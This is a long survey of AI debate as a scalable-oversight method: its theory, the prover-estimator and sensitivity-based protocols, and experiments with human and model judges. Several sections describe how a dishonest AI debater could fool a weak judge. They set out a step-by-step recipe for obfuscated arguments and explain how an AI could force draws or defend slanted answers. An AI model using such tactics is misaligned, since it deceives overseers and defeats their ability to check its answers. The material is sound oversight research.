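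In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) doubt that AI's advantage over people is best described as computing power. They argue that even a superhuman AI is unlikely to solve the hardest cases of NP problems, let alone PSPACE problems, and that its advantage more likely comes from having learned facts about the world that people have not. They also note that an AI may be unable to learn a winning strategy even if one exists. In their model, the debaters do not know the judge's standards and have to work them out from the verdicts. The researchers construct cases in which opposing debaters never learn to give the right answers, whereas cooperating ones learn after a fixed number of mistakes.

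### Dividing a real question into steps

Unlike a calculation, an ordinary argument doesn't come already divided into steps. Someone has to divide it, and the words may change meaning from one step to the next. Barnes and colleagues ran into this problem in debates about physics puzzles. One debater argued that when trapped air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but this doesn't make the tub overflow. If it means the ice and the air pocket together, displacing more water would make the tub overflow, but the amount displaced doesn't increase.

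The debater could defend each step by choosing the meaning that made it true, although no single meaning made both true. A judge who examined only one step would find nothing wrong. Barnes and colleagues addressed this with cross-examination, in which the honest debater asks a copy of the opponent what "the iceberg" means and then attacks whichever step that meaning makes false. They found the method promising in several examples, but thought a sufficiently evasive debater might still defeat it.

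Sometimes a judge can check a step without understanding the subject. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute in an advanced branch of mathematics. Both debaters agree that the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique. A judge who has never heard of these terms can still conclude that the free functor is unique. Irving and colleagues expect this example to make readers uneasy, and note that people often reason with complex concepts in ways they cannot reduce to such rules.

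Weighing evidence is also hard to divide into parts. If the pieces of evidence add up, Alice can state the total and Bob can challenge one item, as with the bill. But it is less clear what Bob should challenge when each piece changes how much the others matter.

### A judge who is right about every step

Suppose a correct calculation has a million steps and the judge would assess 99.9% of them correctly. If Bob picked a step at random, the judge would wrongly reject the calculation about once in a thousand debates. But a dishonest Bob who knows which thousand steps the judge gets wrong can pick one of them and win every time. The judge therefore has to be right about every step that a debater might choose.

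Asking more people does not help if most of them make the same mistake. The noisy oracle does not solve this problem, because the model defines the right answer as the one that human judgments lead to. If people share a bias, a perfect debate will reproduce it. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) suggests ways to make debate less vulnerable to such errors. In a comment on that post, Wei Dai asked how an experiment could measure people's error rate on questions to which nobody has a reliable answer.

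Wrong verdicts can do more damage when an AI learns from them. In many standard learning problems, a learner that receives *k* wrong labels can keep its mistakes close to *k* in the long run. Lechner and colleagues prove that learning from debates can be much more sensitive to errors. For any number *d* greater than 1, they construct a problem on which the best learner makes *d* mistakes if the judge is always right, but at least a fixed fraction of *d* × *k* mistakes if the judge is wrong *k* times. When *d* is 100, each wrong verdict can cause dozens of wrong answers.

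## What if nobody can find the flaw in a false argument?

In the debate about counting primes, Bob wins because he can always tell which half of Alice's range contains the error. But in 2019 Barnes and colleagues found that a human expert could be sure an argument was wrong but unable to find the mistake.

Their debaters argued about puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics* before judges who knew less physics. One puzzle concerned two pipes with water squirting out of them. Barnes played both sides of this debate. She believed that without friction the water had to squirt equally far from both pipes, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she could argue as follows:

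1. By Bernoulli's principle, the pressure in a fluid is lower where the fluid flows faster.
2. The pressure is therefore higher in one pipe than in the other.
3. Higher pressure makes water squirt further.
4. So water squirts further from the pipe with the higher pressure.

As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this was wrong but could not point to the faulty step. She could have used the perpetual motion argument instead, which is short and appealing. But then the judge would have had to weigh two whole arguments about physics, whereas a debate is supposed to narrow the dispute to one small claim.

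In an obfuscated argument, both debaters may know that the conclusion is false, but the argument is too long or confusing for either of them to find the error. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that they could apparently construct one for every physics question they had been studying. Barnes was more cautious in an interview with Filan (2021), saying that the team had written a number of these arguments and judged informally that a debater could get good at making them with practice, but had not shown this in a rigorous experiment.

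### How to build an obfuscated argument

Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime. This number has 617 digits and is the product of two large primes, which nobody had found when Barnes and Christiano wrote about it. Both debaters can run a fast test that shows the number is not prime but does not reveal its factors.

A number that is not prime has a factor no larger than its square root. Alice splits the range up to the square root in two and claims that neither part contains a factor. Exactly one of these claims is false, and she chooses the dividing point so that Bob has only an even chance of guessing which. She then splits the part he picks in the same way. After 30 rounds, the chance that Bob is still following a false claim is 1 in 2³⁰, or about one in a billion. Once he guesses wrong, everything Alice says after that is true. Cross-examining copies of Alice would not help him, because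 they do not know where the factor is either.

Barnes and Christiano did not expect this trick to work, because Bob could explain to the judge that finding a factor is far harder than checking the proof behind the fast test, so his failure to find one means little. But they also gave a general recipe for subjects where the trick is harder to recognise. Alice picks a relevant-sounding sub-claim that is probably true if her answer is right, and about equally likely to be true or false if it is wrong. She argues that the sub-claim is true and that it supports her answer, then defends each of those statements in the same way.

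The recipe is easiest to follow in formal logic. To defend a false statement F, Alice picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true, and claims "A" and "if A, then F". If A is true, the claim "if A, then F" is false, and if A is false, the claim "A" is false. She can split each claim again in a way that still leaves only one false claim. Ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 claims, of which 1,023 are true. Alice does not have to know which claim is false, or even whether F is false.

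### The damage to both uses of debate

When a debate tests an existing answer, an obfuscated argument can get a wrong answer accepted. In an earlier example, surviving a debate raised confidence in an answer from 60% to 74%, because right answers survived more often than wrong ones. If obfuscated arguments let wrong answers survive as often as right ones, confidence stays at 60%. More debates do not help if none of the new opponents can find the flaw either.

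When debate serves as an incentive, an AI that foresees this can give a wrong answer and defend it with an obfuscated argument. Suppose such an argument for "lightning" leaves the judge unable to decide what caused the power cut, and an undecided debate counts as a draw. Then "lightning" earns as much as "transformer". An AI that gains 0.2 from giving a slanted answer, as in the earlier example, will now always give it. More debates or a larger reward will not deter it, because it never loses. Barnes told Filan that a dishonest debater who can force a draw is as worrying as one who can win, since a method that keeps producing draws is useless.

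The same weakness affects training through debate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists a solution to obfuscated arguments as one of the conditions for training to produce an AI that pursues the right goals.

### Why a judge cannot reject every long argument

The judge could reject any long argument if the opponent says it contains an error somewhere. This would stop obfuscated arguments, but a dishonest Bob could say the same about a correct proof.

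A correct argument and an obfuscated one look almost identical to the judge. In both cases, one debater says that a long argument is sound, and the other says that it contains an error but cannot say where. If the judge checks claims at random, every claim checked in the correct argument will be true, and so will nearly every claim checked in the obfuscated one. If one claim in 1,024 is false, a judge who checks 100 of them will miss it about nine times in ten.

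Honest debaters often need long arguments too. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest arguments about the physics puzzles. Each had around 30 claims when less than half written, and an error in any one of many claims could have undermined the whole argument. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on the smallest claims, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

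An expert's reasoning may be much shorter than a version a layperson could check, because it uses concepts and shortcuts that the layperson lacks. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) makes the same point about AI. An AI may be able to check an answer with a short calculation even when the version a person could check is too long for the AI to write out. Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscated arguments by requiring that longer version to be written out in full, so it cannot help in such cases.

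An expert may find an argument suspicious without being able to explain why. Barnes told Filan that in mechanics she might distrust a complicated argument about forces, because arguments about energy are generally simpler. In quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like, and the judge of a debate is usually in that position.

### Prover-estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras change what Bob has to do. He no longer has to find the false claim. He only has to say how likely each claim is to be true, and Alice has to show that he is wrong. The debate goes as follows:

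1. Alice, the prover, gives an answer, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely it is to be right.
2. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob estimates the probability that each sub-claim is true.
4. Alice picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 with that sub-claim, until a person can judge the claim that remains.

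In each round, Alice predicts whether Bob's estimate for a claim is higher or lower than his estimates for its parts imply. She gains the difference if she is right and loses it if she is wrong, and Bob loses whatever she gains. In the last round, Bob's estimate is compared with the person's judgment instead.

Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime and splits the range of possible factors into four parts. Neither debater has any idea which part contains the factor. Bob says that exactly one of her four claims is false and that each has a 75% chance of being true. Suppose a person could now check whichever part Alice picks. If she says that Bob's estimate is too low, she gains 0.25 when the claim is true and loses 0.75 when it is false:

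0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0

If she says it is too high, her expected reward is also 0. She can expect a positive reward only if she knows something about the factor's location that Bob's estimates do not reflect.

An honest Alice can profit, because Bob cannot deny a true claim without making an error that she can point to. Suppose she correctly says that most of 99 papers find that a drug works, because 66 of them do. Bob puts the chance that most do at only 20%. If he then gives accurate estimates for the individual papers, they imply that Alice is right, and she gains 0.8.

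Bob could try to hide his error by doubting the papers. To overturn the majority, at least 17 of the 66 papers would have to fail. If he gives this an 80% chance, he underestimates each paper by about 0.2, even if he spreads his doubts evenly. Alice picks one paper and says that his estimate is too low. Under the rules, rewards grow each round, here by a factor of 4, so Bob now loses about as much for an error of 0.2 as he did for an error of 0.8 in the round before.

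This works only because Alice's argument is stable, meaning that small errors about the sub-claims cannot cause a large error about the claim. Suppose instead she claimed that a plan would succeed, and the plan needed all 100 of its steps to work. Bob could justify an 80% chance of failure by understating each step's chance of success by only 0.8 percentage points. Even with rewards four times as large, Alice would gain only 0.032 by exposing one of these errors, so Bob could get away with denying a true claim.

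### What prover-estimator debate guarantees

The number ρ (rho) measures stability. If each sub-claim's probability is off by at most some amount, the claim's probability is off by at most ρ times that amount. ρ is about 4 for the 66 papers and 100 for the plan.

The main theorem has two parts. First, if Alice can answer every sub-claim correctly and her argument is stable, she can secure an expected reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any Bob, where d is the number of levels of sub-claims. With a ρ of 4 and three levels, that is 1/256. Second, if Alice sometimes answers wrongly, some Bob can always hold her average reward to 1/256 times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a margin that he can shrink by doing more computation. This is true even if she uses unstable or obfuscated arguments. If she is right on 90% of questions, for example, her average reward against that Bob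 is at most 0.9/256 plus the margin.

Alice therefore needs stability to defend true answers, but even without it she cannot gain by giving false ones. The researchers describe stability as a condition for usefulness, not for safety. After training, a person could compare Alice's average reward with the guaranteed amount to see whether she had learned to answer correctly. In this example, the comparison would require very many debates, because a 10% error rate changes her reward by only about 0.0004.

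The theorem shows that a suitable Bob exists, but it does not give a practical way to find one. The proof constructs him with a procedure that requires the right answers at every step, so nobody could run it. The bound on his computation also grows by a factor of about eight with each additional sub-claim Alice makes at once, so it is useful only when she splits each claim into a few parts. For 99 papers, it would be astronomically large.

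Alice and Bob must also have similar knowledge. In the discussion accompanying *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Irving explained that a stronger Alice could make arguments Bob could not defend against. For instance, if she knew which range contained the factor, she could pick another range and reliably profit from Bob's estimate of 75%.

### Sensitivity-based debate

Li and colleagues later proposed a simpler protocol. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. If Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive to errors in the sub-claims, she loses at once. If her argument is not too sensitive, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, and they continue with that one until a person can judge what remains.

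In the earlier example, Alice claims that most of 99 papers support a statistical method. If that is false and she relies on 66 of the papers, checking one of those 66 at random has at least a 1/4 chance of catching a lie. If she relies on only 50, the chance may be as low as 1/50.

The sensitivity of an argument is the inverse of this guaranteed chance, so it is about 4 for two thirds and 50 for a bare majority. This number is ρ in prover-estimator debate. If the rules set a limit of 4, Alice loses immediately when she relies on 50 papers. Bob can calculate the sensitivity from Alice's statements and the rule for combining them, so he doesn't need to know whether any of those papers is wrong.

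Bob should sometimes pick some sub-claims more often than others. Suppose the method is justified only if one crucial experiment is sound and most of 99 papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. She could support a false conclusion with one lie about the experiment, but she would need 17 lies about the papers. Bob should therefore pick the experiment about one time in five and otherwise pick one of those 66 papers at random. If the conclusion is false, he then has at least a one-in-five chance of catching a lie, whether Alice lied about the experiment or the papers.

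With three levels of sub-claims and a sensitivity of 4 at each, one run of the debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false answer. About 190 runs, each with one human judgment, would catch it 95% of the time, since (63/64)¹⁹⁰ is about 5%. If Alice could rely on a bare majority of 50 papers at every level, the chance per run could fall to 1 in 125,000, and a 95% chance of catching the false answer would take about 374,000 runs.

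An honest Alice wins every run if the person never makes a mistake. If the person wrongly rejected a true claim 1% of the time, an honest Alice would have only about a 15% chance of winning all 190 runs. The person could forgive a few losses, but would then need more runs to tell an honest Alice from a dishonest one. Li and colleagues exclude this problem by defining the right answer in terms of human judgment.

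### Comparing the two guarantees

Both protocols cover the same class of problems, but sensitivity-based debate gives stronger guarantees.

| | Prover-estimator debate | Sensitivity-based debate |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the next sub-claim | Alice, after seeing Bob's estimates | Bob, at random |
| What Bob has to work out | Probabilities that Alice cannot improve on | How many lies would overturn the claim |
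| Where the guarantee holds | On average over many questions | On every question |
| How Bob should play | It depends on how Alice plays | The same way against any Alice |

Under an average-case guarantee, Alice may learn to answer almost every question correctly but still get a few wrong, and these could be the ones that matter most. In sensitivity-based debate, every false answer has a 1/64 chance of being exposed in each run, so enough runs will expose any of them.

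The guarantee for prover-estimator debate also relies on a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player, Alice, commits to a strategy and the other, Bob, then chooses the best reply to it. A Bob who does well against one dishonest Alice may do badly against another, so the researchers recommend updating Bob several times during training for each update to Alice, to give him time to learn the best reply.

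Li and colleagues describe honest play in sensitivity-based debate as a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning it is the best choice whatever the opponent does. They expect this to make training more stable. Strictly speaking, Bob could do better by going straight to the lie if he knew where it was, but he does not need to know.

### Why no protocol can do much better

Most of the 190 runs in sensitivity-based debate end in a true claim even when the answer is false. Any protocol that treats human judgment as a black box would have to do most of this work too.

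To prove this, Li and colleagues imagine a judge who has Bob's honest help, sees the whole tree of sub-claims and can ask Alice anything. Whichever claims this judge tends to check, some set of rarely checked claims would reverse the answer if they were false. Those could be the false ones, in which case the judge's checks would usually come out the same whether the answer was right or wrong.

If the sensitivity is 4 at each of three levels, the judge needs at least 58 human judgments to be right 95% of the time about both true and false answers. The protocol's 190 runs are a little over three times this minimum. The result holds for every argument, not just the hardest ones, provided the claims at the bottom are all different.

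The proof assumes that Bob can learn about the claims only through human judgments. If Bob understood the subject, he might know where to look for the flaw. Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could use that knowledge without bringing back the problem of obfuscated arguments.

### True claims without a stable argument

A true answer can fail under both protocols if Alice has no stable argument for it. Mathematical proofs are the clearest case, because one false step can invalidate the whole proof. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests requiring computer-checkable proofs in the language Lean for mathematical claims and keeping debate for claims that rest on uncertain evidence. A plan in which every step has to succeed has the same weakness, but a computer usually can't check it. A true claim may also lack a stable argument if it depends on a close count,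 such as 50 of 99 papers supporting it, and no other evidence is available.

Knowledge from experience is also hard to support with a suitable argument. A model may rely on a rule of thumb because it worked throughout training. To defend the rule, the model could say how well it worked on each half of the training data and let its opponent challenge either figure. But as Barnes told Filan, neither debater is likely to remember the data in enough detail to know which figure is wrong.

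Independent evidence can sometimes make an argument stable. If three independent lines of evidence each have a 90% chance of being right, the majority is right about 97% of the time, and no single error can change the result. Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that an argument with enough independent evidence always has a stable version. But the protocol does not check whether the evidence is independent. If all three lines rest on the same faulty measurement, the majority is no more reliable than any one of them, and the judge may accept a false answer.

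Researchers disagree about how much progress this is. In the same discussion, Barnes praised the mathematics of prover-estimator debate but did not think it solved her original examples. She had always assumed that a judge could stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The difficulty was doing so without also ignoring honest arguments. She thought the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. She also hoped for a protocol that could identify cases where the debaters would easily find a flaw if there were one, because failing to find one in those cases is good evidence that the argument is sound.

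Experiments have not settled how often obfuscated arguments arise in practice. Irving said in 2025 that later studies had been too underpowered to detect them. Another researcher, Jacob Pfau, proposed a test of how often stable arguments are available. Two debaters see a textbook's proof of a theorem, which the judge cannot see, and argue over whether the proof uses some other theorem. The dishonest debater may describe a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one has to explain why a textbook would be more likely to use the actual proof. Pfau did not know what independent evidence for that claim would look like.

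## Do judges reject more wrong answers after a debate?

The proofs assume debaters who play perfectly. To test debate with imperfect players, researchers take questions whose answers they know, have people or AI models judge debates about them, and count the judges' mistakes. In the experiments below, nobody had trained the debaters by rewarding them for winning, so the results concern debate as a test of existing answers.

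### Debates about a text the judge cannot see

Much of the early work used QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts. In 2022, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues tested one-turn and two-turn debates between people. According to Kenton and colleagues, neither significantly improved the judges' accuracy.

Michael and colleagues had more success in 2023, with skilled human debaters who could read the text and judges who could not. The judges were more accurate after a debate than after consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that many of their errors in consultancy happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Hiding evidence is harder in a debate, since either debater can quote a passage the other would rather leave out. GPT-4 was not yet a good enough debater to give judges the same help.

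Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, compared debate with consultancy using AI debaters. Human judges were right 60% of the time without help, 78% after consultancy and 88% after debate. For model judges, the figures were 48%, 54% and 76%. The human judges' confidence also matched their accuracy better after debate. Judges became more accurate as the debaters became better at winning, a result Michael highlighted in the 2024 talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*.

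Part of this success comes from hiding the text from the judge. A judge who has not read a story can only guess what happened in it, so a quotation gives the judge missing evidence, as a revealed pixel did in the image experiments. Debate helps less when the judge can read the text, so some of the gain comes from giving the judge evidence, and less of it from helping the judge check an argument.

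### When the judge sees the whole problem

A judge can usually see all of a proof or program, but the difficulty is telling whether it is right. Google DeepMind researchers studied such cases in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using AI judges and tasks in mathematics, programming, logic and reasoning about images. Judges were more accurate with debate than alone when the debaters could read a text that the judges couldn't, but results on other tasks were mixed. Debate sometimes lowered accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. Its advantage over consultancy was also smaller than in the earlier experiments. But when the AIs could choose which answer to defend, judges accepted wrong answers less often in debate than in consultancy.

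A better judge may help more than better debaters. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) held debates about questions from TruthfulQA, which invite common misconceptions. More capable judges did better. Each debater faced an equally capable opponent, so more capable debaters did not win more often.

A consultant who must lie half the time is easy to beat, so open consultancy is a harder test. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that no known public test had shown any oversight method beating open consultancy with human judges and a leading model as the adviser. The methods it tested did not beat open consultancy either, though experts thought many of the AI-written research guidelines given to participants were unhelpful.

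Some later work doesn't force either debater to lie. In *Agentic Oversight via Dialectic Reasoning*, Ranaldi and Ranaldi (2026) let two models debate only when they disagreed, with each arguing for its own answer. On six tasks, this method with a weaker model as judge did better than relying on a single expert.

### A critic for programs and puzzles

Elasky and colleagues also let the AIs defend their own answers, and gave the judge the problem and the full solution. They used 976 competitive programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require inferring a rule from examples and drawing the correct grid. To determine which solutions were right, they checked programs against hidden tests and puzzle answers against hidden grids. In each of five pairings, a stronger model played both proposer and critic, and a weaker one judged.

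They measured the judge's performance with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. For right solutions, the F1 score is

F1 = 2*a* ÷ (2*a* + *b* + *c*)

where *a* is the number of right solutions accepted, *b* the number of wrong ones accepted and *c* the number of right ones rejected. The score for wrong solutions uses the same formula with the roles reversed, and macro-F1 is the average of the two.

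Suppose 60 of 100 solutions are right. A judge that accepts everything has an accuracy of 60%, but its F1 is 0.75 on right solutions and 0 on wrong ones, which average to a macro-F1 of 0.375. A judge that accepts 54 of the right solutions and 12 of the wrong ones has F1 scores of 0.86 and 0.76, for a macro-F1 of about 0.81. Macro-F1 is therefore low for a judge that always agrees with the proposer.

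The table gives the judge's macro-F1, multiplied by 100, under four conditions. It includes the mathematics problems that Elasky and colleagues added in June 2026 to an online account of the work, *When does debate help a weak judge?*

| Task and models (debaters / judge) | Answer alone | Answer and its defence | Answer and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
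| Logic, Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Code, gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Mathematics, gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
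| Mathematics, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

The second column of scores shows open consultancy, the main comparison. Debate beat it by 14 to 16 points in three of the original five pairings. It made no clear difference in the other two, where the experiment could have detected a gain of about 3 to 5 points. One of the large gains depended partly on the judge's instructions. When Elasky and colleagues gave the judge of the larger Qwen models a simpler prompt, consultancy improved and debate's gain fell from 14 points to 7.3. The longer prompt had told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and work through an example, and the judge responded by inventing counterexamples to correct programs.

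In the three successful pairings, the share of wrong solutions the judge accepted was 7.3 to 10 percentage points lower with debate than with consultancy, and the share of right solutions rejected was about the same. In the earlier example, wrong answers survived half their debates. If they survived only 40%, the chance that a surviving answer is right would rise from 74% to 78%.

The results look different when the baseline is a judge who sees only the answer. Compared with that baseline, adding a critic's verdict reduced the acceptance of wrong solutions by 35 points for the larger Qwen pair and 20.5 points for Gemini, but increased it by 8.5 points for Opus. The Opus judge had been too strict on its own, and adding the critic's verdict also raised its acceptance of right solutions by 33 points.

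The mathematics results also look weaker when compared with the answer-only column. Debate clearly beat consultancy in two of the three mathematics pairings, but consultancy had made each of these judges worse, because hearing only a defence led them to agree too often. With gpt-oss, debate just brought the judge back to about where it would have been without any arguments. Full debate did better than the answer alone in four of the eight rows.

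### What the critic has to add

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for debate to help. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims.

In the two original pairings where debate failed, the critic was 0.7 points ahead of the judge in one and slightly behind in the other. Another test used the same debates with a different judge. With the larger Qwen model in both roles, the score with consultancy rose from 69.2 to 80.5 while the score with debate stayed at about 83, so the gain from debate shrank from 14 points to 3.3. The smaller judge had scored slightly higher with debate than the larger judge did with consultancy. Debate can therefore substitute for a stronger judge, but it helps little when the judge is already as strong as the critic.

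Two programming problems in the first version of *When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, show the second condition most clearly. In one, a program had to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number *s*. The proposer's program treated a request as impossible only if *s* was less than *n*. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs, found that they worked and accepted the program. The critic pointed out that the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. For three nodes that is 5, so a total of 3 is impossible, but the program would not reject it. The judge worked out the minimum for itself, traced the example and rejected the program.

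In the other problem, a program gave the wrong output when *n* was 0, and the critic said so. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, included this case in a table of checks, but the table described a special rule for 0 that the program did not contain. The judge then dismissed the critic's correct objection with high confidence.

Elasky and colleagues sampled transcripts in which the judge had reached the right verdict and looked at how often the judge had done its own checking. In the three successful pairings, judges did so in 91–100% of these cases after a full debate. For gpt-oss-20B, the share fell from 82% in consultancy to 31% in debate, and for Qwen3-4B it fell from 67% to 53%. These two judges tended to summarise what the critic had told them.

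The evidence for the second condition is weaker than these figures suggest. When the critic was right, the larger Qwen pair's judge classified about seven in eight cases correctly (a recall of 0.875). When the critic was wrong, recall fell to 0.466, even though this judge almost always appeared to do its own checks. Some of the drop must come from the questions, since those the critic gets wrong are probably harder. But in every successful pairing, the judge's score also ended within 3 points of the critic's. In the updated account, Elasky and colleagues write that the judges were probably rubber-stamping the critic in many cases.

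If judges copy the critic, a person could get nearly the same accuracy by asking the critic directly for its verdict. But the person needs a judge because they have no reason to trust the critic, and a judge who copies the critic gives them no protection if the critic is dishonest.

Five pairings are also too few to separate the conditions. In the original experiments, the conditions were either all met or all unmet, and the successful pairs were also the most capable. Elasky and colleagues call the rule a hypothesis that fits their results.

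### Two objections to these experiments

One reader objected in a comment that macro-F1 can favour debate just because judges accept fewer solutions after debate than after consultancy. Suppose half of all solutions are right. A judge that accepts half of them at random has a macro-F1 of 0.5, while a judge that accepts nine in ten at random scores about 0.4. Since consultancy makes judges more likely to accept a solution, it could score lower than debate even if debate taught the judge nothing.

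Elasky and colleagues replied by reporting the changes in plain accuracy. Debate beat consultancy by about 11 percentage points in both logic pairings and by 7.6 points in the successful programming pairing. In mathematics, its lead was 5 points with gpt-oss and 2.5 with the larger Qwen pair. The gains are therefore real, but smaller than those in macro-F1.

The same commenter argued that this procedure is closer to an elaborate grader than to an adversarial debate, because the critic may agree and shares the reasoning behind its choice. Elasky and colleagues accepted this description. Their results show how much a critic can help when it is trying to be right, but provide little evidence about one that is trying to win.

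### People who already have an opinion

The human judges in the QuALITY experiments had no views about the stories, but on many real questions a judge has an opinion before the debate begins. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people with mainstream and sceptical views about COVID-19 to assess claims about it. Over 448 debates, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%, a better result than with a consultant assigned a random answer. Debate helped people with mainstream views more than sceptics. Consultancy tended to make people more confident whether or not they were right.

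Carro and colleagues published a larger set of experiments in October 2026, in which people made 507 decisions and AI models made more than 75,000. They wrote 100 pairs of claims, each with one true and one false, on ten technologies that most people know little about. They recruited judges so that about half held a false general belief about the topic. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed is more likely to believe that American policy in the 1970s concerned only exploratory research than that it restricted an existing market.

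Each judge chose one of the two claims, read a debate and chose again. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. In consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The 507 decisions cover five procedures, so the groups were fairly small. In plain debate, 38 of 92 people chose the right answer before the debate and 53 did afterward. This group happened to start well below the 50% that guessing would give, so its accuracy would also have risen if people had become unsure and guessed. Final accuracy was about 9 points higher after debate than after consultancy, a difference that could be due to chance in groups of this size. The result supports debate, but the 16-point rise probably overstates how much people learned from the arguments.

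Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate changes what people believe about a topic as a whole. Some judges read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about a related one. Their accuracy was 58.4%, almost the same as for the debated claim. But the margin of error ran from 49% to 67%, so this group may have done no better than guessing.

Confident judges were right more often. Among people who had read a debate about the claim they were judging, including those who later discussed it in groups, 61.3% chose correctly. Only 28% reported a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, but 75% of those chose correctly. Someone using human judges could therefore accept confident verdicts and check the rest further.

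### Model judges with and without opinions

The same debates helped model judges less consistently. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while the changes for GPT-4o and two Gemini models were not significant. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0% after debate, a drop that was not quite significant, and from 84.4% to 76.6% after consultancy. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5% after debate, about what it would have scored by guessing.

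Most of these models had already learned the relevant facts, which left debate little room to help. Carro and colleagues therefore also put a general belief in each judge's instructions, true for half the judges and false for the other half. After debate, Claude Sonnet 4 became slightly more accurate if its belief was true, but its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% if the belief was false. Consultancy instead corrected some judges with false beliefs but misled far more of those with true ones. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate raised the accuracy of judges with false beliefs from 3.5% to 20.2%.

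Instructing a model to hold a false belief is an imperfect substitute for testing a person who holds one. The models had instructions both to respond from the assigned perspective and to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A model that kept its false belief may have understood the debate but followed the first instruction.

### Votes and discussions among judges

If different judges make different mistakes, a panel should reject more wrong answers than one judge. Carro and colleagues combined their human judges' individual decisions into votes. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before debate and 62.5% afterwards. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, the latter being the highest final accuracy of any procedure they tried with people.

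Almost all of this improvement came from the debates. After reading the debates, the same people were individually right 61.3% of the time, so counting votes added about 1 point and weighting them by confidence added about 3 more. The percentages correspond to 72 groups, so the weighted vote was right in only two more groups than the plain one. If each of three judges were right 61.3% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right 67% of the time.

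Discussion did not improve the accuracy of human groups, which rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after the debate and was 62.2% after the discussion. When each person deliberated with two AI models, accuracy went from 54.3% after the debate to 57.1% after the discussion, a change too small to be reliable.

Panels of models sometimes did worse after a discussion. In one test, three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 read a debate and then had to agree on a verdict. Their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during the discussion. Judges in the minority changed their answer 54% of the time, compared with 5% for those in the majority. With a simple vote instead, accuracy rose from 50.5% to 53.8%, but the improvement was not significant.

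The design of these panels made it hard for a vote to succeed, because on half of them most judges started with a false belief. Unless the debate changed some minds, the vote would be wrong about half the time. Going from three judges to seven made no significant difference because the extra judges came with the same beliefs, which is another case of the blind-spot problem.

Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% when the seven judges came from several different models and had different personas, but slightly lowered it when all seven were copies of one model. In the mixed panels, judges who were right but in the minority gave in less often (11% of the time, compared with 17%), and mistaken minorities corrected themselves more often (28%, compared with 9%). Carro and colleagues varied the models and the personas together, so either could be responsible for the difference. They did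 not test a vote without discussion in the mixed panels.

### Why the results differ

Most of these results fit the idea that debate helps when a debater can give the judge something the judge lacks but can check. For example, a debater can quote from a text the judge has not read, or show an input that makes a program fail to a judge who can trace the program but would not have thought of that input. A model that already knows the facts about supersonic aircraft gains little from three short speeches, and a small model that cannot follow the speeches may only become confused.

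The account explains why the size of the benefit varies. Khan and colleagues' human judges were right 88% of the time when debaters could quote from a text, while Carro and colleagues' judges were right 57.6% of the time when debaters had no source to show them. If a judge errs equally often on right and wrong answers, a verdict in favor of an answer multiplies the odds that it is correct by 7.3 (88/12) at 88% accuracy, but by only 1.4 at 57.6%.

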